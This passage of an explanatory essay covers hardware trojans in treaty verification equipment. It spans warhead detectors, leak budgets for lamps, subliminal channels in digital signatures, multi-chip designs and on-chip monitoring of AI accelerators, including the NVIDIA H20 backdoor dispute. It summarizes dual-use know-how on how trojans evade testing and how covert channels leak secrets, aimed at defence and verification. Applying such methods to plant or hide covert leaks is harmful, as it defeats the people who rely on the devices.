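No two chips are alike, because tiny differences in manufacture change how much current each one draws and how fast its signals travel. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) explains that these differences can hide a small trojan even from a tester who has a clean chip for comparison. The trojan that Yang and colleagues built drew only about one part in 40,000 of its processor's power. If two clean chips differed in power by only 1%, that difference would be 400 times the trojan's share. Repeating the measurement averages out noise in the instruments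 but does not remove a steady difference between two chips.

Some methods avoid comparing chips directly, for example by comparing a chip with itself. *LASCA* (2020) uses signal timing, needs no trusted chip, and detected close to 90% of the trojans in selected test circuits. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) looks for anomalies in a chip's electromagnetic emissions without a clean chip, but it targets trojans that have been triggered. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) finds that combining several side channels with ordinary logic tests detects a wider range of trojans than any one of these methods alone. Results on test circuits chosen by researchers overstate how well a method would work against a state that knows the published research.

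Unlike most chip buyers, the monitoring party can record the power use and emissions of its three samples and then take them apart. If it finds nothing wrong inside, the recordings become a reference for clean chips, within the limits of what its microscopes can detect. Three samples give only a rough idea of the normal range, but that would be enough to reveal a large difference in the copy chosen for service.

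Circuit boards are easier to test this way because an extra component is much larger than an extra gate. *PDNPulse* (2022) tests a board by measuring the impedance of its power supply network, or how strongly it resists alternating current at different frequencies. It reports finding all three trojans added to a custom two-layer board, with no false alarms. One was a resistor that would let an attacker monitor power use, and it raised the low-frequency impedance from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms. Another was a small transistor that leaked information through an indicator light, which is an obvious concern for a detector whose only output is a lamp. The test requires contact with the board, so the parties would have to do it before sealing the case.

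The host may object to any of these measurements because the recordings can reveal secrets, as with the trojan that Becker and colleagues designed to leak an encryption key. The parties could measure only harmless sources, before anyone loads the warhead template, and let the host keep the recording equipment. The monitoring party would then have to trust that equipment as well.

### What a pass means

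If the chosen detector passes all these tests, the monitoring party can rule out some threats. How many it can rule out depends on where someone might have altered the device.

| Where the change was made | What a pass makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design, layout or masks | A fault or trojan that alters every result | A rare trigger, especially if the reference chip contains it too |
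| Packaging and chip distribution | A worn-out or faulty chip; a copy that behaves differently | An altered chip that behaves normally in tests |
| Circuit board | A wrong or missing part; with impedance tests, many added parts | An added part that was in the agreed drawings |
| Firmware | A wrong limit, if the tests included objects that only just fail | Code that responds only to plutonium or a particular date |
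| Storage and transport | A change since the baseline that affects the tested behaviour | Anything done after the test |

Passing a functional test is much weaker evidence that a device does not leak information. A detector that broadcasts a warhead's spectrum can still light the correct lamp every time, so the host gains almost nothing from functional tests and has to rely on its own examination of the device and a survey for emissions.

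A pass is also weaker evidence if the host controlled the test conditions. If the host owned the test objects, knew which one was in place and could have operated a hidden switch, a correct red lamp shows only that the host left the switch off. Geelhood and colleagues remark that a monitoring party that can't establish a system's credibility would save money by trusting the host's declaration.

The tests still prevent a dishonest host from using a trojan that is always on. The host has to add a trigger that stays inactive during the tests but works during the inspection. A digital trigger usually adds circuitry that the laboratory can look for in its samples. The monitoring party should therefore tell the host that it will test the chosen copy, but not which sources and settings it will use.

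## Limiting the harm from a hidden function that inspection missed

If the detector beside the container has a trojan that every check has missed, the parties can still arrange the device and the inspection so that the trojan achieves little, even though nobody knows what it does or who put it there. They have to treat leaks and false results separately, because a measure against one can make the other worse. For example, adding a second detector to check the first makes a false green lamp less likely, but the warhead's spectrum then passes through two sets of chips, and either could leak it.

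### Five ways out of the detector

Secret data could leave the detector through its lamps, a data link, stray emissions or stored memory, or inside the device when someone takes it off the site. Blocking each of these routes requires the monitoring party to give something up.

| Exit | Countermeasure | Cost to the monitoring party |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Show a single pass or fail, at a fixed time | It sees nothing that would help it recognise a rigged device |
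| Data link | Have none, or let the host read each message first | It must send inspectors for every result, or rely on the host to pass messages on |
| Radio, light, sound and power lines | A shielded enclosure and batteries | It cannot take its own measurements of the device while it works |
| Stored memory | No memory that keeps secret data after power-off | Nothing remains to check if the parties dispute a result |
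| The device itself | The host keeps or destroys it | It never examines the copy that did the measuring |

In their design principles, MacArthur and colleagues ask that equipment suppress radio, infrared, ultraviolet and sound signals, and that no component hold secret information once the power is off. They also suggest windows in the cabinets to help the monitoring party. Because a window lets out light, the parties could cover it with a metal plate during a measurement and look through it before and after. Shielding also has some value for the monitoring party, since it keeps out radio signals that might activate a trojan. The inspectors would still have to check the enclosure, because a host that supplied it could hide a transmitter inside.

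A trojan could store data despite the rule about memory, so the host's real safeguard is to keep the device. The rule also prevents the device from storing the template between visits, so the parties would have to measure the accepted warhead again each time or load the template from a separate store under both parties' seals.

If the host rigged its own detector, destroying it after use would also destroy the evidence. Watching the destruction would not show the monitoring party what was in the chips. Keeping the used detector under both parties' seals is better for the monitoring party and uses up fewer copies, but the host then has to guard it for as long as the treaty lasts, and it may contain secrets.

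### A leak budget for two lamps

The parties allow the lamps as an output, so they need to know how much information a hidden function could leak through them. If a green lamp and a red lamp can each be on or off, they can show four patterns, or two bits per measurement. If the wiring ensures that exactly one lamp is always on, they can show only one bit.

The full spectrum takes about 4,600 bits, since each of its 256 tallies takes about 18. But a dishonest monitoring party might be satisfied with a single fact, such as the share of one isotope in the plutonium to the nearest percent. That share has 101 possible values, so it fits into seven bits.

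The moment when the lamp comes on can carry information as well. The Apple IIe prototype takes between two and three minutes, so a trojan could choose any moment within that minute without attracting attention. The more precisely the monitoring party can time the lamp, the more it learns:

| What the monitoring party observes | Bits per measurement | Measurements to leak the percentage | Measurements to leak the spectrum |
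|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | 1 | 7 | About 4,600 |
| Lamp, timed to a second | 6.9 | 1 | About 670 |
| Lamp, timed to a tenth of a second | 10.2 | 1 | About 450 |
| Lamp, timed to a thousandth of a second | 16.9 | 1 | About 270 |

Even without a trojan, measuring an item that radiates 1% more strongly takes about 1.3 seconds less at 2,000 pulses a second, a difference an inspector could notice with a wristwatch.

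The parties can keep a hidden function from leaking information through the lamps by putting an opaque cover over them and lifting it together five minutes after the measurement starts. The host should also keep the inspectors' cameras away, because a camera might pick up a flicker too fast for the eye to see. The monitoring party then waits a few extra minutes per container and cannot take its own photographs.

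The remaining bit is hard to exploit because the host expects a green lamp for every genuine warhead. If the host stops the measurements at the first unexplained red lamp, the trojan can send information only through the timing of that lamp. A series of 100 measurements then has 101 possible outcomes, a red lamp at one of the measurements or none at all, so it carries fewer than seven bits instead of 100. That is just enough to reveal the percentage, but the trojan would need a memory or a clock to keep track of the series, and the detector needs neither between measurements.

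Stopping at a red lamp could let a host with a fake warhead blame a correct red lamp on a leak and refuse to go on. The container should therefore stay under seal until another copy of the equipment has measured it, as after a breakdown.

### Signatures that leave no room for a message

The detector needs no data link while inspectors are present, but the parties might later leave a detector in a warhead store to send signed results between visits. Simmons showed that a rigged device can hide a message in the random number used to make a valid signature. Common signature schemes have room for a couple of hundred hidden bits, which would be about enough to send all twelve bins of the detector's spectrum.

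One solution is a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, so the device cannot choose among several. The host needs only the public key to check a signature before passing it on, and it cannot forge one because the secret key stays in the device.

A device can hide data in its signatures even if an honest device would always produce the same signature for a given message. In EdDSA, a widely used scheme, the signer calculates the "random" number from the message and a secret, but nobody without the secret can check that a device did so. *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA* demonstrates a high-capacity hidden channel in the scheme and gives signed sensor data as one case in which a device sends enough signatures to leak a large amount of data.

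The device and the host can also produce the random number together. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) does this for the USB tokens that people use to log in to websites. The user's browser sits between the token and the website, much as the host would sit between the detector and the monitoring party.

One possible design gives the token and the browser the same secret starting number, from which the token derives all its keys and random choices. The browser could then repeat every calculation and notice any deviation. But anyone who broke into the browser would have the token's keys, and in a treaty this would let the host forge every result.

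Their own protocol resembles the draw with two envelopes. In outline, the browser commits to a random number, the token replies with its own number in disguised form, and the browser then reveals its number. The token must sign using the sum of the two. The browser can check that the token did so, but cannot work out the token's number or secret key. If the check fails, the browser reports a faulty token and withholds the signature. A similar exchange generates the keys, which prevents the token from using weak or preloaded ones.

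Under this protocol the host could not forge data, and the monitoring party could not receive a hidden message in a signature unless it had also broken into the host's computer. The protection needed only new firmware. It increased the token's login time from 23 to 57 milliseconds, a delay that would be negligible for a detector that measures for minutes.

The guarantee does not cover timing or other signals outside the protocol. Dauterman and colleagues also argue that a token can leak almost nothing about its keys by deliberately failing at a chosen moment. This is less reassuring for a warhead, because a cryptographic key has hundreds of bits and stays almost as secure if a few leak, whereas seven bits may tell a spy everything they want to know about the plutonium.

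Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Provably Secure and Subliminal-Free Variant of Schnorr Signature*, propose another way to share the work of signing, in which a "warden", here the host, helps to produce each signature but cannot sign alone. They assume that the warden is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the agreed steps while trying to learn what it can. A host that intends to cheat may not follow those steps, so the parties would need a scheme that stays secure even if the host deviates from them.

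With any of these schemes, the host should read each message before it leaves. This review catches extra text but not a message hidden in a signature. The host can also release messages at fixed hours so that their timing conveys nothing. Review works best when the host has a key that can check messages but not create them. With a single-key cipher, the host's check comes too late to stop a leak. Simmons warned that a very long message could make that risk unacceptable, and short messages reduce it. Review lets the host withhold data, though not forge it. If the device numbers its messages, the monitoring party will notice a gap and can ask for a visit.

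### Several devices that must agree

Preventing a hidden function from leaking data does not stop it from making a detector display the wrong result. Engineers who can't rule out a faulty part often use several and compare their outputs. The Boeing 777's main flight computer, for example, repeats each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote, as Mavroudis and colleagues note.

The two states could measure each container with three detectors whose chips come from different suppliers, since copies of one design could all contain the same trojan. Suppose each detector has an independent 10% chance of being rigged. If all three must show green, a false green requires all three to be rigged, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But a single rigged detector could then reject a genuine warhead, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is rigged. With a majority vote, two rigged detectors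 could cause either error, and the chance of having at least two is 2.8%.

These figures assume that the three risks are unrelated. If one government can influence all three suppliers, the chance of a false green could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, no better than with a single detector. Suppliers with different names may also buy their chips from the same foundry. Mavroudis and colleagues give the chance that at least one of k chips is sound as 1 − pᵏ, where p is the chance that a given chip is bad, but they acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted way to estimate p.

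Collusion is least likely if the host supplies one detector and the monitoring party another, since the two parties want opposite results. The host might rig its detector to accept every item, but the monitoring party would not rig its own that way. The monitoring party's detector could still reject genuine warheads, and the host would have to let a foreign instrument measure its warhead.

Extra detectors also increase the risk of leaks. Each detector handles the whole spectrum, so a single rigged one could leak all of it, and displaying three results instead of one triples the amount of information the display could leak. A simple circuit could combine the results into one lamp, but the parties would then have to trust that circuit.

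### Chips that never hold the whole secret

The parties can split a secret among several chips, which gives them the benefit of using several chips without giving each one the whole secret. Mavroudis and colleagues did this in 2017 for cryptographic keys, in a device they call Myst. Each chip in a group picks a random number, and the secret key is the sum of these numbers. No chip ever holds the sum. Before revealing its contribution to the public key, each chip sends the others a hash of it. Without this step, the last chip could wait for the others' contributions and choose its own so that the total matched a key it knew. To sign a message, each chip calculates a partial signature, and an ordinary computer adds up the parts.

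One untampered chip in each group is enough to keep the key secret. In a group of three, the key stays secret even if two chips are rigged and work together, or if all three are rigged but don't all collude. This suits a treaty well because a board could carry one chip from the host's foundry and one from the monitoring party's. Even if each party had rigged its own chip, neither would have the other's part of the key.

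The prototype was a board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, each group combining chips from different manufacturers. Decryption took about 119 milliseconds and signing about 517, and adding more chips to a group increased these times by less than 1% because the chips work at the same time. The signing time excludes about 169 milliseconds of preparation per signature, which the chips can do in advance. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one because the chips have to exchange messages. The board could perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second, far more than a detector would need.

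Any chip can stop its group by refusing to cooperate. The parties could avoid this by letting any two of the three chips sign, but then two rigged chips could recover the key. The design also assumes that whoever writes the software and selects the chips is honest, so the two states would have to share that job. Myst protects only the key, so if the detector's converter miscounts the gamma rays, Myst will put a valid signature on a false result.

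A later design also covers ordinary calculations, and still works if one dishonest company made nearly all the chips. In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) built part of a system that two of them proposed with Stefan Dziembowski in 2016. A small trusted circuit splits each input into random-looking pieces and sends them to a group of three untrusted chips, which calculate the answer together. Several groups do the same calculation, and the trusted circuit accepts the majority answer.

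The splitting defeats a trojan that waits for a special input, because no chip ever sees the actual input. A trojan could still wait for a certain number of uses, so testers run each group a random number of times before it goes into service. The trojan then has to guess when the testing will end. If the testers pick a number up to t, and the parties later use the device n times, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

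(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

Here λ is the number of groups, and the brackets mean that half of λ is rounded up. For 100 measurements, up to 40,000 tests and five groups, the limit is 0.01³, or one in a million. The tests would check only the calculation, using invented counts, so the parties would not need 40,000 real measurements.

Bronchain and colleagues built one group for $120 in parts and used it to encrypt data at 2.3 million bits a second. They calculate that 13 groups costing $640 could encrypt a billion bits after a week of testing, with at most a 1 in 2⁸⁹ chance of error. The trusted circuit needs only a few hundred logic gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published circuits for the same encryption, so inspectors could concentrate on it. The one honest chip that Myst needs is a large circuit, and finding many independent factories is difficult. However, Myst is faster and doesn't limit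 the number of uses in advance.

The 2018 design deals only with digital trojans, so it offers no protection against a trojan that responds to a dip in the supply voltage or one that leaks by radio. The trusted circuit also has to accept whatever numbers the converter sends it.

Researchers have since looked for simpler methods. In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues address the same digital trojans but try to avoid the cryptography that earlier designs relied on. *HOACS* (2024) aims to hide secrets from an off-the-shelf processor whose buyer has to distrust everyone in its supply chain.

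### A circuit with 500 large parts

The parties could also leave out the chips that are hard to inspect. In the neutron counter that Kowitt and colleagues described in May 2026, a generator fires short pulses of neutrons at the item. Slower neutrons take longer to reach a detector two metres away, and uranium-235 absorbs many of those that would arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons only between 54 and 58 microseconds and, for comparison, between 95 and 105. Outside these windows, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground, so the circuit never records a spectrum.

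The team compared a thin piece of highly enriched uranium with a piece of depleted uranium that stood in for a fake. The first count divided by the second was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of about six times the measurement uncertainty. The objects were much simpler than a warhead, and the team left out days when the generator's output was unstable.

The circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to handle and of common types such as the 2N3904 transistor. Inspectors can X-ray each part, open it or test it on a bench, and compare it with the agreed drawing and parts list. At an hour per part, checking them all would take about twelve working weeks. The host could begin with the 15 parts that carry raw pulses, which would take two days. After a measurement, the host might destroy those 15 and let the inspectors take the rest home.

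The circuit also handles the leak budget differently from the lamps. A row of small lights shows each count in binary, so a count such as 11,699 takes 14 bits. The host protects its secrets by placing a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the counts depend on both the foil and the warhead. The inspectors compare them with counts from an accepted warhead behind the same foil. The parties fix the measuring time in advance, so the timing reveals nothing.

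Kowitt and colleagues write, "Discrete analog circuits are not inherently immune to tampering or hardware Trojans." They have not worked out how much destructive testing the parts would need or how often the parties should repeat it, and their study does not cover the detector, its power supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator. The design is also less flexible than a digital one, because changing what it measures requires physically adjusting the circuit. Someone could also shift a measurement window without a trojan by slightly turning one of the adjustable resistors that set the windows.

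They suggest that the inspecting party supply n copies and the host destroy all but two, which the parties then use interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at no more than 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2% for ten copies. That is the chance that two particular copies both survive, so it applies only if cheating requires both to be rigged. If one rigged copy is enough, for example to leak data to the inspectors, its chance of surviving among ten is 20%. The inspecting party would have to supply 90 copies to bring that down to 2.2%, which is conceivable for a board of common transistors and resistors but hardly for the neutron generator.

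## Monitoring features in AI accelerators and who distrusts them

Inspectors could check the neutron counter piece by piece because it has only about 500 parts. Several proposals for monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) would instead rely on functions built into AI accelerators, the processors that do most of the arithmetic when companies train and run AI models. A current accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, and it would be both the item under inspection and the instrument used to monitor it.

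*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects. One such rule might require developers to test whether a powerful model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The host would operate the chips, and the monitoring party would want to know what they had computed. So far, the pressure for built-in monitoring comes mostly from American export controls, which large-scale smuggling undermines, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET.

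### What the chips could do

Secure boot checks a chip's firmware and operating system at startup and lets the chip run only software that an approving party, normally the chipmaker, has accepted. Chipmakers already build versions of it into their products. In a treaty, approved software could make each chip keep records of its work and sign them with a private key that the host cannot read. Baker and colleagues ask that disabling secure boot at least leave traces, and they count turning off an optional version as tampering. They think it may be possible to give the monitoring party the power of approval by revoking the chipmaker's keys.

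Confidential Computing is a related feature that lets two parties combine secrets without showing them to each other. For example, the monitoring party could put secret test questions to the host's secret model. Each side encrypts its data and releases it only to a program that both have read, running on a particular chip. The chip then signs the result. This works as an information barrier for software, and if the program outputs only a pass or a fail, that output can leak only as much as the detector's lamps can. NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and the British firm Graphcore have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

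A chip could also sign a certificate for each job, stating for instance that it trained a certain model with certain code and data. Developers have published a limited, open-source version. A system that prevents the host from skipping or deleting certificates remains a proposal. Without it, a host could show the monitoring party only its innocent jobs. The software would also have to recognise models and data that the host had disguised.

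A chip could report its location by answering a challenge from a server in a known place. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore with a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so such an answer would show that the chip is not there. An operator can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so the chip can only seem farther away than it is. A slow network could therefore make an honest customer look suspicious.

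The chip signs its answer with its private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify this key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted it could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer as if it were the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to require new chips, or a second processor beside existing ones, whereas inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. But the remote method would only need to reveal a chip's general location.

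The most intrusive proposal is a chip that slows down or stops unless it periodically receives a new licence. With offline licensing, the licence is a signed file that an operator can carry to the chip, so the chip needs no network connection. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the monitoring party signs a renewal only after seeing acceptable certificates. A hidden data centre would then become useless within weeks or months, even if nobody found it. This remains a proposal and depends on chips that resist physical tampering, which Baker and colleagues consider a major technical challenge.

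### Who fears what

Which party finds the chip hard to trust depends on who designed it, who made it and who operates it.

| Chip | Host's concern (certification) | Monitoring party's concern (authentication) |
|---|---|---|
| US-designed, operated in China and monitored by the US | The chip leaks Chinese models and data, or somebody abroad can stop it | Operators extract the key, replace the software or move the chip |
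| Chinese-designed, operated in China and monitored by the US | The test programs and keys that the US supplies leak data | The designer left a way to run work without a record, or to sign false records |
| Made in a third country, for either of them | The factory added a leak for the monitoring party | The factory weakened the reports for the host |

In the first case, the monitoring party's own industry supplies the instrument, much as American inspectors supplied their own neutron counters under New START. Authentication is the easier task, because an American auditor can ask the designer how the chip works. Tampering is still a concern, since the chip sits in the host's building for years. China has the harder task, because without the layout it could hardly find a function that the designer had built into every copy.

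The second case resembles a detector supplied by the host, so most of the doubt is on the American side. The United States would have to trust signatures made with keys that a Chinese company put into the chip. Even if the United States took over approving the system software, the circuit that checks the approval would still be Chinese. If the two states monitored each other, both would face this problem, because Chinese inspectors would have the same doubts about American chips in American data centres.

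A third country is often involved in the first case as well. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the most widely used accelerators, has the Taiwanese foundry TSMC make many of them, including a 2025 order for 300,000 H20 chips meant for China, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW. Taiwan is hardly neutral, because China claims the island and the United States arms it. If NVIDIA shared the layout, both governments could check the chips against it for changes made at the foundry, but this would not reveal anything hidden in the design.

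### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA developed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted exports of the company's stronger chips in 2023. The US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA.

In a statement quoted at length by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that "serious security issues" with NVIDIA's chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Citing China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, it told the company to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents. The state news agency's English account, Xinhua's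 *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said only that people had alleged such risks.

The statement did not name the experts or describe a circuit, a signal or a test. Its two specific points were about a bill in Congress and the state of a technology, and neither shows that the H20 contained that technology. The regulator could reasonably fear that a future law would require it. There was also a precedent for the broader worry, since American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in the UN's camera relays in Iraq.

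NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a longer denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that hidden controls weaken every user's security because attackers can find them too. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The post seems to have been aimed at American policymakers as well, since it also rejected controls that some of them wanted.

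A designer's denial cannot serve as certification. In its post, NVIDIA calls for "independent validation" as a general principle but does not offer Chinese engineers the layout, the firmware's source code or a joint examination. The post also leaves open what counts as a backdoor, as with the test interface in the ProASIC3. If NVIDIA decides which firmware a chip accepts, it has some control over the chip through a documented feature, although an operator would still have to install the firmware. No statement from either side mentions an examination of an H20.

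Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice would also have helped Chinese chipmakers, so it is weak evidence that the authorities had found anything.

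President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could ship the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee, and the government began to review such exports case by case, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Few chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres this way. NVIDIA said in August 2026 that its revenue from them was near zero, and in November that it had stopped selling the H200 under licence.

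### Bills and products for locating chips

The Chinese regulator was worried about the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced in May 2025. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that the first version required tracking technology and left room for later measures, including remote kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

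Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, gave a different account in November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. Even if Foster is right, building a location check is much easier than building one that a hostile government's engineers cannot defeat.

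The Chip Security Act may not lead to any new function inside a chip. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so a customer who knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable".

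A bill in the US Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

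The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders agreed to attach to the same package, aims to stop sales to China of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If both became law, the newest American chips in China would mostly be smuggled. Their operators would have a strong incentive to disable a tracker, unlike a treaty partner, who would have agreed to one.

NVIDIA already offers Fleet Intelligence, which it first announced as an optional service for data centre operators. A program on each server collects readings such as temperature and power use and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA has published the program's source code and says the program cannot change the server's settings. On recent chips, the program also requests firmware measurements from the accelerator, which signs them with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. A second NVIDIA service compares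 the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

The published code helps a host because its engineers can read what the program sends and compile it themselves, though they cannot inspect the chip's design this way. The monitoring party gets less assurance, because NVIDIA designs the chip, supplies the reference values and runs the service that compares the chip with them. An American auditor might accept this, but a foreign government would be relying on one American company at every step. The check also confirms only that the chip and its firmware are authentic, so an untampered chip in the wrong country can still pass.

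EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence infers a GPU's location from server data and communication delays. NVIDIA's technical description does not explain such a check and mentions only that operators can view their chips in groups enrolled at the same location. If the location depends partly on what the operator enters, it is closer to a declaration than a measurement.

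On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made the service compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. They must use it to confirm the identity and location of their chips during US government audits. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 accelerators, and the company plans physical checks after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

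Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data centre accelerators in 2023 alone, so the service covers at most a few percent of the chips in use. The new rule also changes the terms Reber defended in 2025, when he contrasted software that customers choose and control with controls built into hardware. The neoclouds know about the software, but they can no longer decline it if they want to keep buying.

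### Why a feature that can stop a chip is different

A chip that only reports can harm its host by revealing too much or by falsely reporting a violation, which the two governments can then dispute. If another party can also disable the chip, the damage happens before the governments can dispute the decision. A state that ran its hospitals, banks and armed forces on such chips would have to consider that a rival might disable them during a crisis. Baker and colleagues warn that built-in enforcement makes violations easier to prevent but also raises the risk of hostile use.

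An error or theft is far more serious with so many chips than with ten detectors. A failed detector would delay one inspection, but anyone who stole the key that signs licences or shutdown orders, or found a flaw in the circuit that checks them, could affect every chip of that type at once. Reber calls such a control a "single point of failure" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

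Isolating the chips from the internet would protect the host from a remote kill switch, because the command could not arrive, but not from an expiring licence, which stops the chip unless a renewal arrives. A host could ask for several months of licences in advance to gain time in a dispute, but the chips would then also keep running for those months if the host broke the agreement.

The usual reply is that no party should be able to act alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose a licence needs signatures from two of three bodies: the host, the monitoring party and a third state. The monitoring party could not stop the chips by refusing to sign, because the host and the third state could renew the licence without it. The host could not renew the licence alone. If all three had to sign, each would have a kill switch, since any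 one could let the licence expire. The arrangement therefore works only if several parties must agree before the chips stop, and the two rivals still have to find a third state that both trust.

This protects the host from misuse of the agreed mechanism and makes a single stolen key much less dangerous. It does not protect against a designer who has hidden a second way to stop the chip, because a trojan could work without the signatures. The host would still need to certify the chip itself.

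Baker and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the monitoring party would see every licence request but could not refuse any. A small, known set of the host's own chips would approve the requests. The monitoring party would watch all communication with these chips, so it would notice requests from chips that the host had not declared. If somebody sabotaged the approving chips, the host could lose its licences, so it would want spares in secure storage.

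### Six obstacles to trusting the chip

Both parties must be able to trust a feature for it to be useful, even if it only reports. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips. The first two concern past and present practice, and the researchers consider the other four inherent.

| Obstacle | Why it matters | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security of leading companies | NVIDIA now sells firmware checks as a routine service, but a sale is not a test |
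| Weak security practices | Chipmakers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products | NVIDIA published the code of its monitoring program, which is not part of the chip |
| Performance against security | Companies have an incentive to ship faster chips sooner | No clear change |
| Untrusted supply chains | The monitoring party may distrust both designer and manufacturer | Better software for comparing chip images with a layout, tested on chips of 28 nanometres and larger |
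| Untrusted surroundings | The host controls the building and the network | NVIDIA plans physical checks after delivery |
| Lack of adaptability | Nobody can repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture | No clear change |

As evidence of the first obstacle, Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related features. The iPhone is a more hopeful case. Bypassing its secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Apple learned from many attackers over many years, whereas AI chips have had less attention.

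The security experts interviewed often recommended giving AI chips a hardware security module, a separate region devoted to security that is simpler to protect. NVIDIA's accelerators instead use a processor with broader duties. One expert also said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. A dedicated module would probably make an attack harder, but not too hard for a state.

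The last and most expensive obstacle is replacing existing accelerators. Baker and colleagues' figures put the cost at $120 billion, for four million accelerators at $30,000 each. NVIDIA's firmware checks cover only the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can collect readings from the older Hopper chips, but it does not verify their firmware, and NVIDIA does not say why. An agreement that relied on this service would leave firmware unchecked on any older chips still running.

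The supply chain is the hardest of the six for two rival states because money alone cannot solve it. A company can hire attackers, slow its release schedule or add cameras to a data centre, but each state would still need a reason to trust a chip designed or made by the other, or by somebody close to it. Baker and colleagues think extensive disclosure of designs, followed by checks on the hardware, might provide that reason. Location software for export control avoids this problem because the United States trusts NVIDIA enough to let it run the checks.

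Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip features will probably remain open to circumvention unless there is a major effort to secure them, possibly including replacing millions of chips, though they allow that existing features might be good enough. They attribute this difficulty to using the same chip for both the work and its verification, because improving the chip's security can delay or slow a product that customers buy for its speed. They therefore also consider separate monitoring devices that the parties could design for security alone and attach to the accelerators.

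## Checking AI accelerators and the devices attached to them

Suppose a host runs a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, and a security feature in each one signs a record of the chip's work for the monitoring party. Both parties would need confidence in these chips, as they did in the radiation detector.

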